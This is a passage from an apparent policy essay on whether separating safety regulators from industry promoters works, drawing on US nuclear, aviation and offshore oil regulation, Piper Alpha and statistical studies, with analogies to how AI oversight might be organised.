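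The AEC published the first study but not the update, whose working papers became public only in 1973. Neither study properly calculated how likely such an accident was, so even a regulator with no interest in promotion might have hesitated to publish the update's figures alone. But the AEC could have published them with a warning that the likelihood had not been properly calculated, as it had in effect done with the first study in 1957.

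The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) handling of emergency cooling is harder to defend. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it can melt if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. Engineers had relied on the containment building, a heavy structure around the reactor, to keep the radiation in. In October 1967 an AEC task force concluded that the building might fail, and the danger was greatest in the larger reactors that utilities were then ordering. Safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, which pumps fresh water into the core.

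There was very little experimental evidence that these systems worked. The AEC planned to build a test reactor in Idaho to find out, but the project was poorly managed, and the AEC diverted money from it and from other safety research to the fast breeder programme. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of choice, because a new type of reactor is a much more visible achievement than a reassuring test of an existing one.

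In late 1970 and early 1971 researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a mock-up with a core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency cooling water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The mock-up was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real systems would fail. But nobody had expected the result, which cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict what would happen in such an accident.

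According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC tried to keep the tests from the public and even from its oversight committee. Utilities were demanding faster licences at the time, and the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim standards for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

After news of the tests got out, critics attacked the standards, and the AEC held public hearings that it hoped would settle the matter. The hearings began in early 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half. They revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the standards, and they led to small but important improvements in the final rule.

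The AEC sometimes acted against the industry's wishes. The interim standards would have forced some plants to run at lower power. That same month, the AEC proposed cutting the radioactive releases it allowed from plants about 100-fold, over the industry's protests. One utility executive called its licensing process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". The regulators were also short of staff. Between 1965 and 1970, their caseload grew by about 600% and their numbers by about 50%, so each had nearly five times as much work.

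The AEC's approach also changed before Congress restructured the agency. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told nuclear companies that the AEC would stop fighting their political battles and act as a referee. He chose not to appeal a court ruling that required much broader environmental reviews, although utilities feared long delays. Some environmentalists were pleased, but the AEC never regained their trust.

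### What Congress moved in 1974

Nixon asked Congress for a separate licensing agency after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, apparently because he expected it to license plants faster. Opponents of nuclear power wanted the AEC split because they thought it was too lenient. Both groups could support the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, although their aims conflicted.

The Act sent the AEC's weapons work, research and promotion to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which the Energy Department absorbed three years later. Licensing, rule-making and inspection went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The NRC has five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Under the Act, the president can remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though how much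 this limit binds the president depends on how far the Supreme Court lets Congress restrict dismissals.

At first the NRC did much the same work as the AEC's regulatory staff. The main difference was that its safety judgments were final, so officials who wanted to build more reactors could no longer easily overrule them.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators didn't realise what was happening and sharply reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment held, and very little radiation got out.

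President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. Its report, *The Need For Change* (1979), concluded that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. An NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

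Several of the investigators' examples support this. As early as 1975, the NRC had considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents, but it delayed after an industry group objected. It was reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants that already had licences, and it made little use of its power to fine companies.

Other failures had little to do with promotion. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe and neglected smaller leaks, which were more likely and which operators would have to manage themselves. In September 1977 operators at a similar plant in Ohio had also cut off their emergency cooling by mistake. An NRC inspector spent about five months in 1978 trying to get his superiors to take the problem seriously, which could have happened even at an agency that cared only about safety. He finally went to two of the commissioners, who met him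 one week before the accident at Three Mile Island.

The investigators also found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing that it neglected wider safety problems. When a problem affected many plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. This is a difficulty for the theory behind separation, because a regulator with no promotional duties still has some tasks that are easier to count than others. The NRC could count the licences it issued more easily than the accidents it prevented.

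Devanney's *TMI Lessons* calls the two main reports on the Three Mile Island accident "products of the establishment" that went easy on accountability, though he accepts that they are factual. The presidential commission stressed that it had studied only one accident. Its evidence on the NRC's habits is strong because it took more than 150 depositions and questioned the officials involved, but the NRC was only four years old at the time of the accident, and that was a short time for a new agency to change its staff's attitudes.

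The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency, whom the president could dismiss at will. It thought the NRC suffered more from confused leadership than from political interference. As a check on the administrator, it proposed an outside committee that would report on the agency to the president and Congress every year. The government kept the five-member commission.

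The NRC changed a good deal anyway. It set stricter requirements for training and testing operators, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and created an office to look for warning signs in reports from working reactors. It also required a plan for evacuating people within 10 miles of each plant. State governments could then obstruct a reactor by refusing to take part in the planning, as New York did with the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The AEC of the 1950s would probably not have accepted such a risk to the industry.

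These reforms came only after the accident, which alone might have forced an undivided AEC to make many of them. Separation probably made it easier for the NRC to adopt rules the industry disliked, but the NRC still did not find the main weaknesses before the accident.

### Did the new regulator stifle the industry?

The opposite charge is that the NRC made nuclear power too expensive to build. Utilities ordered 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966, 31 in 1967 and 17 in 1968. After 1978 they ordered none for decades. Orders stopped before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident can't have started the decline. The NRC opened in 1975, so the timing is consistent with Devanney's view that separating regulator from promoter caused the decline.

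The orders of the 1960s are a poor baseline for the cost of later plants, because their prices partly reflected a sales promotion rather than the real cost of building a reactor. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, or about $128 per kilowatt of capacity. It expected to lose money but hoped to attract other customers. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies together lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped.

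Utilities also ordered much bigger plants before they had experience of running them. By the time Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had issued permits for 38 larger ones. Problems with these designs would have raised costs under any regulator. Licensing had also slowed before the split. A construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months in 1970. After the oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly, so utilities needed fewer new power stations of any kind.

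High interest rates make it even harder to say how much of the cost was due to regulation. Suppose a company has borrowed $1 billion to build a plant and a new safety rule delays the opening by two years. The delay adds about $82 million to the debt at 4% interest and $210 million at 10%. The rule is the same in both cases, so it would be misleading to blame the regulator for the whole difference, but the delay would not have happened without the rule.

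Figures on orders and costs can show that nuclear power became unattractive to American utilities, but not how much of this was due to the NRC, let alone to the split between regulator and promoter. A better test would compare similar plants under different regulators and count the changes each regulator required, though it would not show which changes were worth the money.

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences after the accident, resumed in 1980, and then licensed more than 40 reactors for full power over about nine years, so it was clearly willing to let plants open. But most of those reactors had received their construction permits in the mid-1970s, so the figure does not show whether companies decided against building other plants because they expected trouble with the NRC.

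### The international rule, Japan and India

Most countries with nuclear power have since accepted separation as a principle. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each member country to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. A similar rule for AI would keep oversight away from the Pentagon, which uses AI, as well as from the Commerce Department's trade officials, who promote it.

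The Convention leaves each government to decide what makes a separation effective, and relies on members to review one another's reports instead of imposing penalties. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's more specific criteria, a regulator should be institutionally separate, with fixed terms for its officials and limits on removing them for political reasons. It should also have its own budget and hiring powers, and report to someone without conflicting responsibilities.

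Japan belonged to the Convention while its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) quotes an anonymous former American nuclear official as saying that engineers at TEPCO, the plant's operator, had known a 16-metre tsunami was possible, but the regulator had not acted.

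An independent Japanese inquiry called the Fukushima disaster "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. This is the clearest case of a regulator failing while it was part of a body that promoted the industry. But it doesn't cleanly test whether separation helps, because officials and a company can also collude when the regulator is a separate agency.

Japan created a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012. It took years to restart even a quarter of the reactors that had been running at the start of 2011. Devanney would blame that delay on the regulator's independence. One of the American officials thought Japan had needed the new system to persuade the public to accept any restarts. Both could be right, since a regulator that people trust may also be slow.

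India's regulator met none of the international criteria when the state auditor examined it. In *Activities of Atomic Energy Regulatory Board* (2012), the Comptroller and Auditor General of India found that the board, set up by executive order in 1983, depended for its budget on the Department of Atomic Energy, whose activities it was supposed to regulate. The government could remove the board's chairman before his term ended, and he reported to the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, who also ran the department.

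The board couldn't make its own safety rules or impose fines, and the maximum fine for breaking the rules was 500 rupees, then worth about $10. In 1981 an expert committee had recommended giving it a basis in law. Over the next three decades the department drafted amendments, sent them to other ministries and withdrew them. A bill to create a new authority reached parliament only in September 2011, six months after Fukushima. Promoters had little reason to hurry, and the delay may be the best evidence in the Indian case for the theory of neglected tasks. But the audit examined the board's powers and procedures, so it can't show that a stronger board would have prevented any particular accident.

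An Act of 2025 opened nuclear power to private companies and finally gave the board a basis in statute, which answers the auditor's first complaint. It is too early to judge whether the board will be independent in practice. That will depend on who chooses its members, who sets its budget and whether it penalises state-owned plants as readily as private ones.

### The American regulator loses some of its independence

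While India was strengthening its regulator's legal position, the United States was weakening that of the NRC. Congress made the first, modest change with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which told the NRC to add to its mission statement that it should regulate efficiently and not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Even supporters of a separate regulator tend to accept some duty like this, and the Act kept the NRC's duty to protect the public.

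President Trump has since put much more direct pressure on the NRC. A February 2025 order made its rules subject to review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that Breyer used as a model. In May 2025 another order directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The administration dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson that year, and the NRC lost its general counsel and top operations official. An administration official reportedly told the NRC to "rubber-stamp" reactor designs that the Energy Department had already approved.

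Former NRC commissioners and senior staff discussed these events in February 2026 at a private online meeting hosted by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. Bowen and Ponangi summarised the discussion in March without identifying the speakers. One said that Hanson had been fired without cause and that commissioners might now be more cautious about resisting the White House. Another expected that the public would in future see only proposed and final rules, not the written votes in which commissioners explain their decisions.

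People who used to run an agency are likely to defend it, and supporters of the orders would say that the NRC needed outside pressure to change. Some at the meeting agreed that reforms could make the NRC more efficient. One participant did not think the changes necessarily posed an immediate danger, but worried that the officials responsible would have left by the time any problem appeared.

Several participants argued that weakening the NRC would also hurt the industry. American companies rely partly on the NRC's reputation to sell reactors abroad, and foreign regulators have treated it as a model. One participant said established reactor developers such as TerraPower, X-energy and Kairos were satisfied with the NRC, and that start-ups that didn't work with it were behind the May 2025 orders. If so, some promoters value an independent regulator because its approval means more to customers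 and the public.

The Energy Department has also begun licensing new reactors itself, with help from NRC staff. The department follows internal orders that the energy secretary can change at any time, and it publishes much less about each application than the NRC does. It still has the job of developing nuclear power, which it inherited from the AEC. Some companies may therefore be able to choose a promoter as their regulator again, although Congress has not repealed the 1974 Act.

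## Aviation and offshore oil: what separation changed and what it did not

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, but in 1996 it addressed the same complaint about conflicting roles in aviation by changing a few words in a statute. An interior secretary split up the offshore oil regulator in 2010 and 2011, and a later secretary recombined much of it in 2026.

### The duty to promote flying

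The U.S. Congress' *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* (1958) created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and, in the words of its long title, provided for "the regulation and promotion of civil aviation". The agency's head had to regulate flying in a way that promoted both its development and its safety, and also had to promote and develop civil aeronautics in general.

On 11 May 1996 a fire broke out in the hold of ValuJet Flight 592, which crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had packed old oxygen generators without their safety caps. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA. After a fire on another airliner in 1988, the board had urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds, but the FAA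 had decided that the benefits didn't justify the cost.

Critics thought the FAA had been too kind to ValuJet, a fast-growing budget airline. In June Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to give the FAA "a single primary mission: safety", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *A Call for FAA to Change, From Ground Up*. Industry observers doubted that this would be enough, because the enthusiasm for new airlines extended to the FAA's administrator, David Hinson, who had once run a budget start-up.

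The decision about the holds doesn't prove that the duty to promote flying did any harm. Breyer would want any regulator to compare costs with benefits, and one with no promotional duty might have reached the same answer. But people who worried about airlines' finances may have overestimated the cost. The FAA did require the equipment in 1998, but by then a crash had made the benefits much easier to see.

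### What Congress changed in 1996

Congress amended the law that October, in a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate" in U.S. Congress' *104th Congress Public Law 264*. It made three changes to the list of things the FAA must treat as being in the public interest:

- It put a new item first: "assigning, maintaining, and enhancing safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce".
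- It struck the words "its development and" from the item on regulating air commerce, so that the FAA now regulates to promote safety but not growth.
- It cut "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" to "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics", and added "including new aviation technology".

A separate section had required the administrator to encourage the development of civil aeronautics and air commerce. The House wanted to remove the promotional language there too, but the Senate wanted only to add safety. Congress followed the Senate, inserting "safety of" before "air commerce" and leaving the rest, and the section's new heading still began with "Promotion".

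In their joint report, the negotiators from the two chambers wrote that the U.S. Congress did not intend "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions" and wanted to address "any public perceptions" that promotion might conflict with safety. Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* describes the amendment as removing the language about promoting aviation. The amendment did remove the reference to promotion from one list, but the duty largely survived. Under the current U.S. Code, the administrator must still encourage the development of civil aeronautics, the expansion of congested airports and the training of aerospace professionals.

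Ranking safety first may have helped in some arguments inside the agency, since an official who wanted to delay an approval could now cite the statute. But the multitask theory gives little reason to expect more, because the same people still did both kinds of work.

The FAA also kept its other ties to the industry. In the same law, Congress noted that the agency was "a major purchaser" of computers and radar for the air traffic control system it runs, and that its approval helped manufacturers sell their products around the world. One stated purpose of the law's funding reforms was to make the FAA more efficient "for the benefit of the aviation transportation industry".

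### How Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

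Congress had long allowed the FAA to delegate some of its work to private individuals. In 1996, Congress counted more than 6,000 doctors whom the FAA had authorised to decide whether pilots were medically fit to fly. The FAA also authorised aircraft makers' engineers to approve designs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 1993 that the FAA was delegating up to 95% of its certification work.

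The FAA had traditionally appointed these engineers itself. Under a system it introduced in 2005, an approved company could choose and manage them. When Boeing had to show that a component met a safety rule, the FAA could check the evidence itself or delegate the task to Boeing's certification unit. If it delegated, a Boeing employee would examine Boeing's evidence on the government's behalf and sign the approval. A few dozen FAA staff supervised the unit's roughly 1,500 members.

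The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published its investigation of the MAX in September 2020. It blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the investigators saw no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

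Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials who let Boeing leave the system out of the pilots' manual didn't know about the change. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA reported potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

FAA officials made mistakes too. The investigators described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists after Boeing objected. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

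A panel of experts appointed by the transportation secretary had been less critical in January 2020. It considered the certification system sound overall and recommended improving delegation instead of abandoning it. The two groups disagreed about how badly the system had failed, but neither thought the FAA could easily do all the work itself. The agency's acting head had told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

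Changing the statute did so little because the FAA depended on Boeing for engineers and for knowledge of the design, and would have done so even if Congress had deleted all the promotional language in 1996. A separate safety agency with the same budget would have needed Boeing's engineers just as much. It might have been more willing to support its own specialists when Boeing objected, but it couldn't have acted on a test result that nobody had shown it.

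In December 2020, after the crashes, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual members of these company units, forbids companies to interfere with them and requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. These changes did not require a new agency. The law has not solved every problem at Boeing. In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts.

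Some proposals for AI would also have private organisations do much of the regulating. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) suggest that governments set safety outcomes and license private regulators, which would compete to sell their services to AI companies. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time. Clark and Hadfield treat the MAX as a warning about mixing public and private regulation, and their plan would remove one fault in how the MAX was certified, because the examiner would no longer work for the company that made the product. But the company would still choose and pay its regulator, so the plan would work only if the government noticed and punished lenient regulators.

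An AI overseer as small as CAISI would almost certainly have to delegate some of the work if Congress told it to certify every frontier model. It would probably use the developers' own test results, and perhaps their staff. Moving it out of the Commerce Department would not change that. It would need enough specialists of its own to repeat the most important tests, and a legal right to see results the developers found embarrassing.

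The FAA still has an explicit duty to promote commercial space launches, which it also licenses. Federal law directs the transportation secretary to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" these launches, and the FAA carries out that duty. Congress has barred the agency until 2028 from making most kinds of rules to protect the people on board, so that the industry can gain experience first. The FAA must still protect people on the ground, and it can delay a launch for that reason. Comparing the agency's regulation of spaceflight and aviation could help show whether the promotional wording matters, though rockets and airliners are so different that the comparison would be difficult.

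### One agency to lease, collect and inspect

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982. The agency decided which areas of the seabed to offer, auctioned the leases and collected royalties on the oil and gas. It also wrote the safety rules, approved each well and inspected the rigs.

These jobs could conflict when an inspector stopped production. If a field produces 50,000 barrels a day, oil sells for $80 a barrel and the royalty is 18.75%, the government earns $750,000 a day from the field. An inspector who stops production for ten days delays $7.5 million of that revenue. The oil is still there, so most of the money isn't lost, and it goes mainly to the Treasury, not the agency. But the official who approved the shutdown would work for the same director as the people who had to explain the fall in revenue.

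On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). The cement at the bottom of the well had failed to hold back the oil and gas, and the crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them.

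President Obama appointed a national commission, which reported in January 2011. It blamed the companies' decisions, but called the root causes "systemic" and included the regulator among them. In the commission's view, the agency had a financial incentive from the start to promote drilling, and had put revenue ahead of safety. Companies had moved into deeper and more dangerous water, while the agency's funding and expertise had not kept up. Its rules included no procedure for the pressure test whose results the crew had misread.

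The commissioners also blamed Congress and successive presidents for not giving the agency enough support to impose stricter rules, which the industry had resisted for years.

### Carrigan's defence of the structure

In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan argues that combining several jobs in the Minerals Management Service was not the main cause of its failure, although his own comparison of federal agencies found that those with more programmes performed worse.

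The staff who collected royalties had little say over safety rules and worked largely apart from those who oversaw drilling, under different managers and in different cities. Carrigan thinks the agency put leasing and production first because Congress, presidents and much of the public wanted more domestic oil. Offshore drilling had also seemed fairly safe for many years, so few people outside the agency demanded closer inspection. On this account, a separate safety regulator would have faced the same political pressure and received little more money.

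The agency's best-known scandal partly supports him. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with people from the companies. Most of this misconduct occurred in a programme that sold the government's share of oil and gas, and did not involve safety inspectors. But another report in May 2010 found that inspectors in Louisiana had also accepted gifts from companies, a problem that moving the royalty collectors elsewhere would not have fixed.

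Carrigan's argument is more convincing about royalties than about leasing. The same part of the agency planned lease sales and regulated drilling, so physical distance didn't protect safety there. Even if the pressure to drill came mainly from politicians, the agency's structure may have made it easier for them to get their way. An independent safety chief could at least have told Congress publicly that the inspectors couldn't keep up.

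### Three bodies, then two

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency to be split up in May 2010, while the well was still leaking. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over royalties that October. A year later, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over inspection and enforcement.

Salazar ordered the creation of the leasing and safety bureaus about eight months before the independent commission reported. The NRDC, an environmental group that opposes the recent merger, nonetheless says in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* that they were created on the commission's recommendation. The commissioners wanted a stronger safety authority within the department, whose head would have technical expertise and serve a fixed term, but Congress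 never created it. The leasing and safety bureaus had separate directors, but both answered to the same assistant secretary.

The safety bureau had only one mission, but it started badly and neglected important parts of its work. In 2016 the GAO found that the bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses, and that it still used pre-disaster procedures to investigate accidents and enforce the rules. In 2022 the GAO warned that the bureau had done little about the risk of cyberattacks on offshore equipment, which it had known about for years. In 2024 the GAO said the bureau was failing to make companies remove old wells and platforms on time.

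The bureau did enforce a new requirement for companies to manage safety systematically, and in 2016 it issued much stricter rules on controlling wells. But separation gave it little protection from a change of president. It relaxed some of the 2016 rules in 2019, under President Trump, and tightened some of them again under President Biden.

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The revenue office remains separate. The two old bureaus keep the powers they need during the transition, so they still partly exist in late 2026.

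In his order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Burgum blames Deepwater Horizon mainly on the companies' operational failures, not on how the old agency was organised. He criticises the duplication of managers and computer systems, and keeps all existing safety rules in force. The department carries out more than 12,000 offshore inspections a year, and Burgum expects a single bureau to make better use of its experts. But he also wants the merger to serve a promotional aim, advancing the administration's "energy dominance" priorities.

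Burgum keeps royalties separate to avoid "any future potential conflicts of interest", so he accepts part of the argument for separation. But it is hard to see why that argument should apply only to royalties. The government earns them only if it leases the seabed and companies drill there, and one director now oversees both leasing and safety.

The industry supports the merger, arguing that two agencies with overlapping duties cause inconsistency and delay. Energy lawyer Jim Noe said that people had discussed reuniting the bureaus ever since the split and that the oil industry had not forced the decision, according to Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026). The first Trump administration had considered a similar plan. Opponents say the merger brings back the old conflict, and senior Democrats in Congress have asked the GAO to investigate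 the reorganization, according to the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026).

The new agency's director has nine months from the order to settle its structure, including "clear internal lines of authority" for safety, and a year to report on improvements to inspection. If those lines let the inspection chief stop production without the director's approval, the chief would keep some of the old bureau's independence.

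The first acting director, Matthew Giacona, was also acting head of the leasing bureau, according to Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*. *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reported that by late August Giacona was preparing to join Halliburton, an oilfield services company. Halliburton had supplied the cement for BP's well in 2010. His move doesn't show that he favoured anyone, and officials also leave single-purpose regulators for the companies they regulated. Limiting such moves would address that problem more directly than any reorganisation.

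Secretaries ordered both the split and the merger without an Act of Congress. This let the government separate the functions quickly in an emergency and reverse the separation just as quickly once the emergency had faded. If a president separated AI oversight from promotion by executive order, a successor could undo it in the same way.

### Piper Alpha

Britain went further than the United States and moved offshore safety to another part of government. On 6 July 1988 gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and the fire killed 167 people. Workers on the night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance.

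The Department of Energy was responsible both for developing Britain's oil and for offshore safety. A government committee reviewed this arrangement in 1980, and most of its members supported it, but its trade union members dissented. One of the department's inspectors had visited Piper Alpha only weeks before the disaster.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. He called the department's inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use as a test of safety". The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. In 1991 it moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which already regulated dangerous workplaces on land and had no responsibility for oil production.

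Cullen also wanted to change how the regulator worked. Inspectors had mostly checked whether a platform complied with detailed rules. Under the new system, each operator had to write a *safety case* identifying what could cause a major accident and showing how it had reduced the danger. The operator could run the platform only if the regulator accepted the safety case. This approach is close to the "affirmative safety" that Wasil and colleagues propose for AI.

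An important reason Britain chose the Health and Safety Executive was its experience with this kind of regulation. Britain therefore gained a more independent regulator, a more suitable one and a new method at about the same time, and nobody can say with confidence how much each of these changes contributed. Norway also made companies responsible for managing their own risks in the 1980s, but the same directorate oversaw both oil resources and safety until 2004. So a government can adopt the method without separating the two roles, though this doesn't show that the method works equally well with or without separation.

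### What before-and-after comparisons can't prove

Major disasters are so rare that a long period without one is weak evidence that a reform worked. Suppose the old American structure would have led to one great offshore blowout every 30 years on average, and the split halved the risk to one every 60. The separate bureaus lasted almost 15 years without another spill on the scale of Deepwater Horizon. Assuming blowouts happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of 15 years without one would be e^(−15/30), or about 61%, if the split had done nothing, and e^(−15/60), or about 78%, if it had halved the risk. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should therefore raise the probability that the split halved the risk from 50% to only about 56%.

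Smaller accidents and inspection results provide more data, but they are imperfect measures of a regulator's performance. A stricter regulator may record more violations because it looks harder, and the regulator that finds the fewest minor faults may not be the best at preventing a rare catastrophe.

The timing of reforms also makes their effects hard to judge. Governments usually reorganise a regulator just after a disaster, when companies are frightened, insurers are asking questions and Congress is willing to pay for inspectors. Safety would probably improve for a while even without the reorganisation. Governments tend to attempt mergers after a long period without a serious accident, so people may blame the next accident on the merger even if it would have happened anyway.

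The risk of dying on an American airliner fell by about 80% in the decade after 1998, according to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry. Better equipment and the sharing of data on near misses are more likely explanations than the 1996 amendment, whose drafters said it changed nothing about how the FAA worked. The record somewhat supports Clayton's claim that America promoted aviation and safety together. But American airline statistics exclude the two MAX crashes, which happened abroad, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft.

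## Do governments police leniently what they own or profit from?

Major accidents are rare, so two statistical studies compare many agencies or facilities at once. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail*, the dissertation behind his later book on the offshore regulator, compared US regulators that have other jobs with agencies that don't. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared how well publicly and privately owned facilities obey environmental law, and how often regulators punish them. Neither study looked at a government that holds shares in private companies, as the US government now does in about 40 cases, so both should be applied to AI with some care.

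### Regulators with other jobs

Under President George W. Bush, the White House budget office rated nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Each rating included a score from 0 to 100 for how far the programme had achieved its goals. Carrigan averaged the scores of 1,062 programmes within each of 144 agencies, giving more weight to better-funded programmes.

The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work scored 47.9 on average. The 95 that did no regulating averaged 56.2, and the 11 that only regulated averaged 63.3. After allowing for funding and political leanings, Carrigan estimated that agencies with mixed roles scored about 9.5 points lower than the rest. The estimate was almost the same when he allowed for differences between departments. For AI, the most useful comparison is between agencies with mixed roles and those that only regulate, but 11 agencies are too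 few to measure that gap precisely.

These scores don't measure leniency. An agency could do well by meeting an easy goal, and a Cato Institute review of the book points out that a heavy-handed regulator might also score well. The Bush administration was also rating its own programmes, and agencies with a conservative reputation got higher marks. An agency as conservative as the Interior Department would score about 11 points higher than one as liberal as the Labor Department. Carrigan's estimate allows for this bias, but the bias is larger than the effect he was looking for.

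In his results, mixed agencies' regulatory programmes scored almost the same as the rest of their work, 49.0 against 48.2. This counts against the simplest argument for separation, because the regulatory programmes should have scored worse if the agencies were sacrificing regulation to their other missions. However, ratings based on stated goals could easily miss the neglect of hard-to-measure work that the multitask theory predicts.

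Carrigan also tested whether the performance gap arose because staff in mixed agencies were confused about their purpose. In government surveys, 29% of these staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% in each of the other two groups. Confusion explained some of the gap, but combining roles still mattered after he accounted for it. Agencies that combined other kinds of work, such as research and grants, mostly showed no significant gap, so variety alone doesn't explain the rest.

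Carrigan still sees a case for combining roles whose tasks need a lot of coordination. His main example is the offshore regulator, which the Interior Department created partly because two older bureaus had failed to coordinate leasing with drilling supervision.

This exception might cover an AI tester that works closely with the government's own users, because users discover faults that testers need to know about. It applies much less well to a department that tests models and also owns shares in the company that makes them, because an investor and a tester have little work to coordinate and there are good reasons to stop them from talking to each other.

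### Public power plants and waterworks

Konisky and Teodoro studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 larger water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. They controlled for factors such as facility size or water source, past violations, and local poverty and unemployment.

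| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules in a given year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent clean-air violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Breaches of drinking-water health standards | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
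| A fine after a clean-air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The differences in compliance are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke clean-air rules in a typical year, and public ownership raised the probability of a violation by about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the clean-air comparison to other kinds of facility, the gap was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the facilities had too little in common.

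The evidence that regulators punish public facilities less is weaker, since only one of the three results is significant. Konisky was more definite in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), saying that when public facilities break the rules, "the government is less likely to come down hard on them." The evidence supports his claim reasonably well for fines but not for other penalties.

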